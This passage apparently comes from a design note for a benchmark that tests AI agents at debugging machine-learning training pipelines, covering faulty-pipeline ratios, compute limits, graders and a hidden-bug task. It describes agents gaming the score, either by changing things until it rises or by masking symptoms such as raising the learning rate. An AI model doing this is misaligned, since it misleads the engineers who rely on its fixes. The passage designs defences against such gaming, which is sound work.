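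Some of the pipelines should be correct. Otherwise an agent can assume there is a fault and keep changing things until the score rises. Suppose 10 of 100 pipelines are faulty, and an agent flags 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the correct ones. It raises 8 true alarms and 18 false ones, so an engineer who followed its advice would waste most of their effort.

The compute budget should allow short experiments but not comparisons of many full runs. An agent that can run enough seeds to average out the noise doesn't need to understand the pipeline. With a smaller budget, it would have to freeze a batch, compare log-probabilities or build a toy task.

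Grading by the reward curve would let an agent pass by hiding the symptom, as a higher learning rate did in the TRL case. A better grader would require the agent to name the cause. It would also run the repaired code on saved batches and compare the gradients with those of the correct version.

In some tasks, the agent should not be told that there is a bug. For example, it could get a library with a fault like DeepSpeed's, which weakens only the SFT baseline, and be asked whether a new mixed-policy method beats that baseline. It would fail the task if it reported that the new method won.
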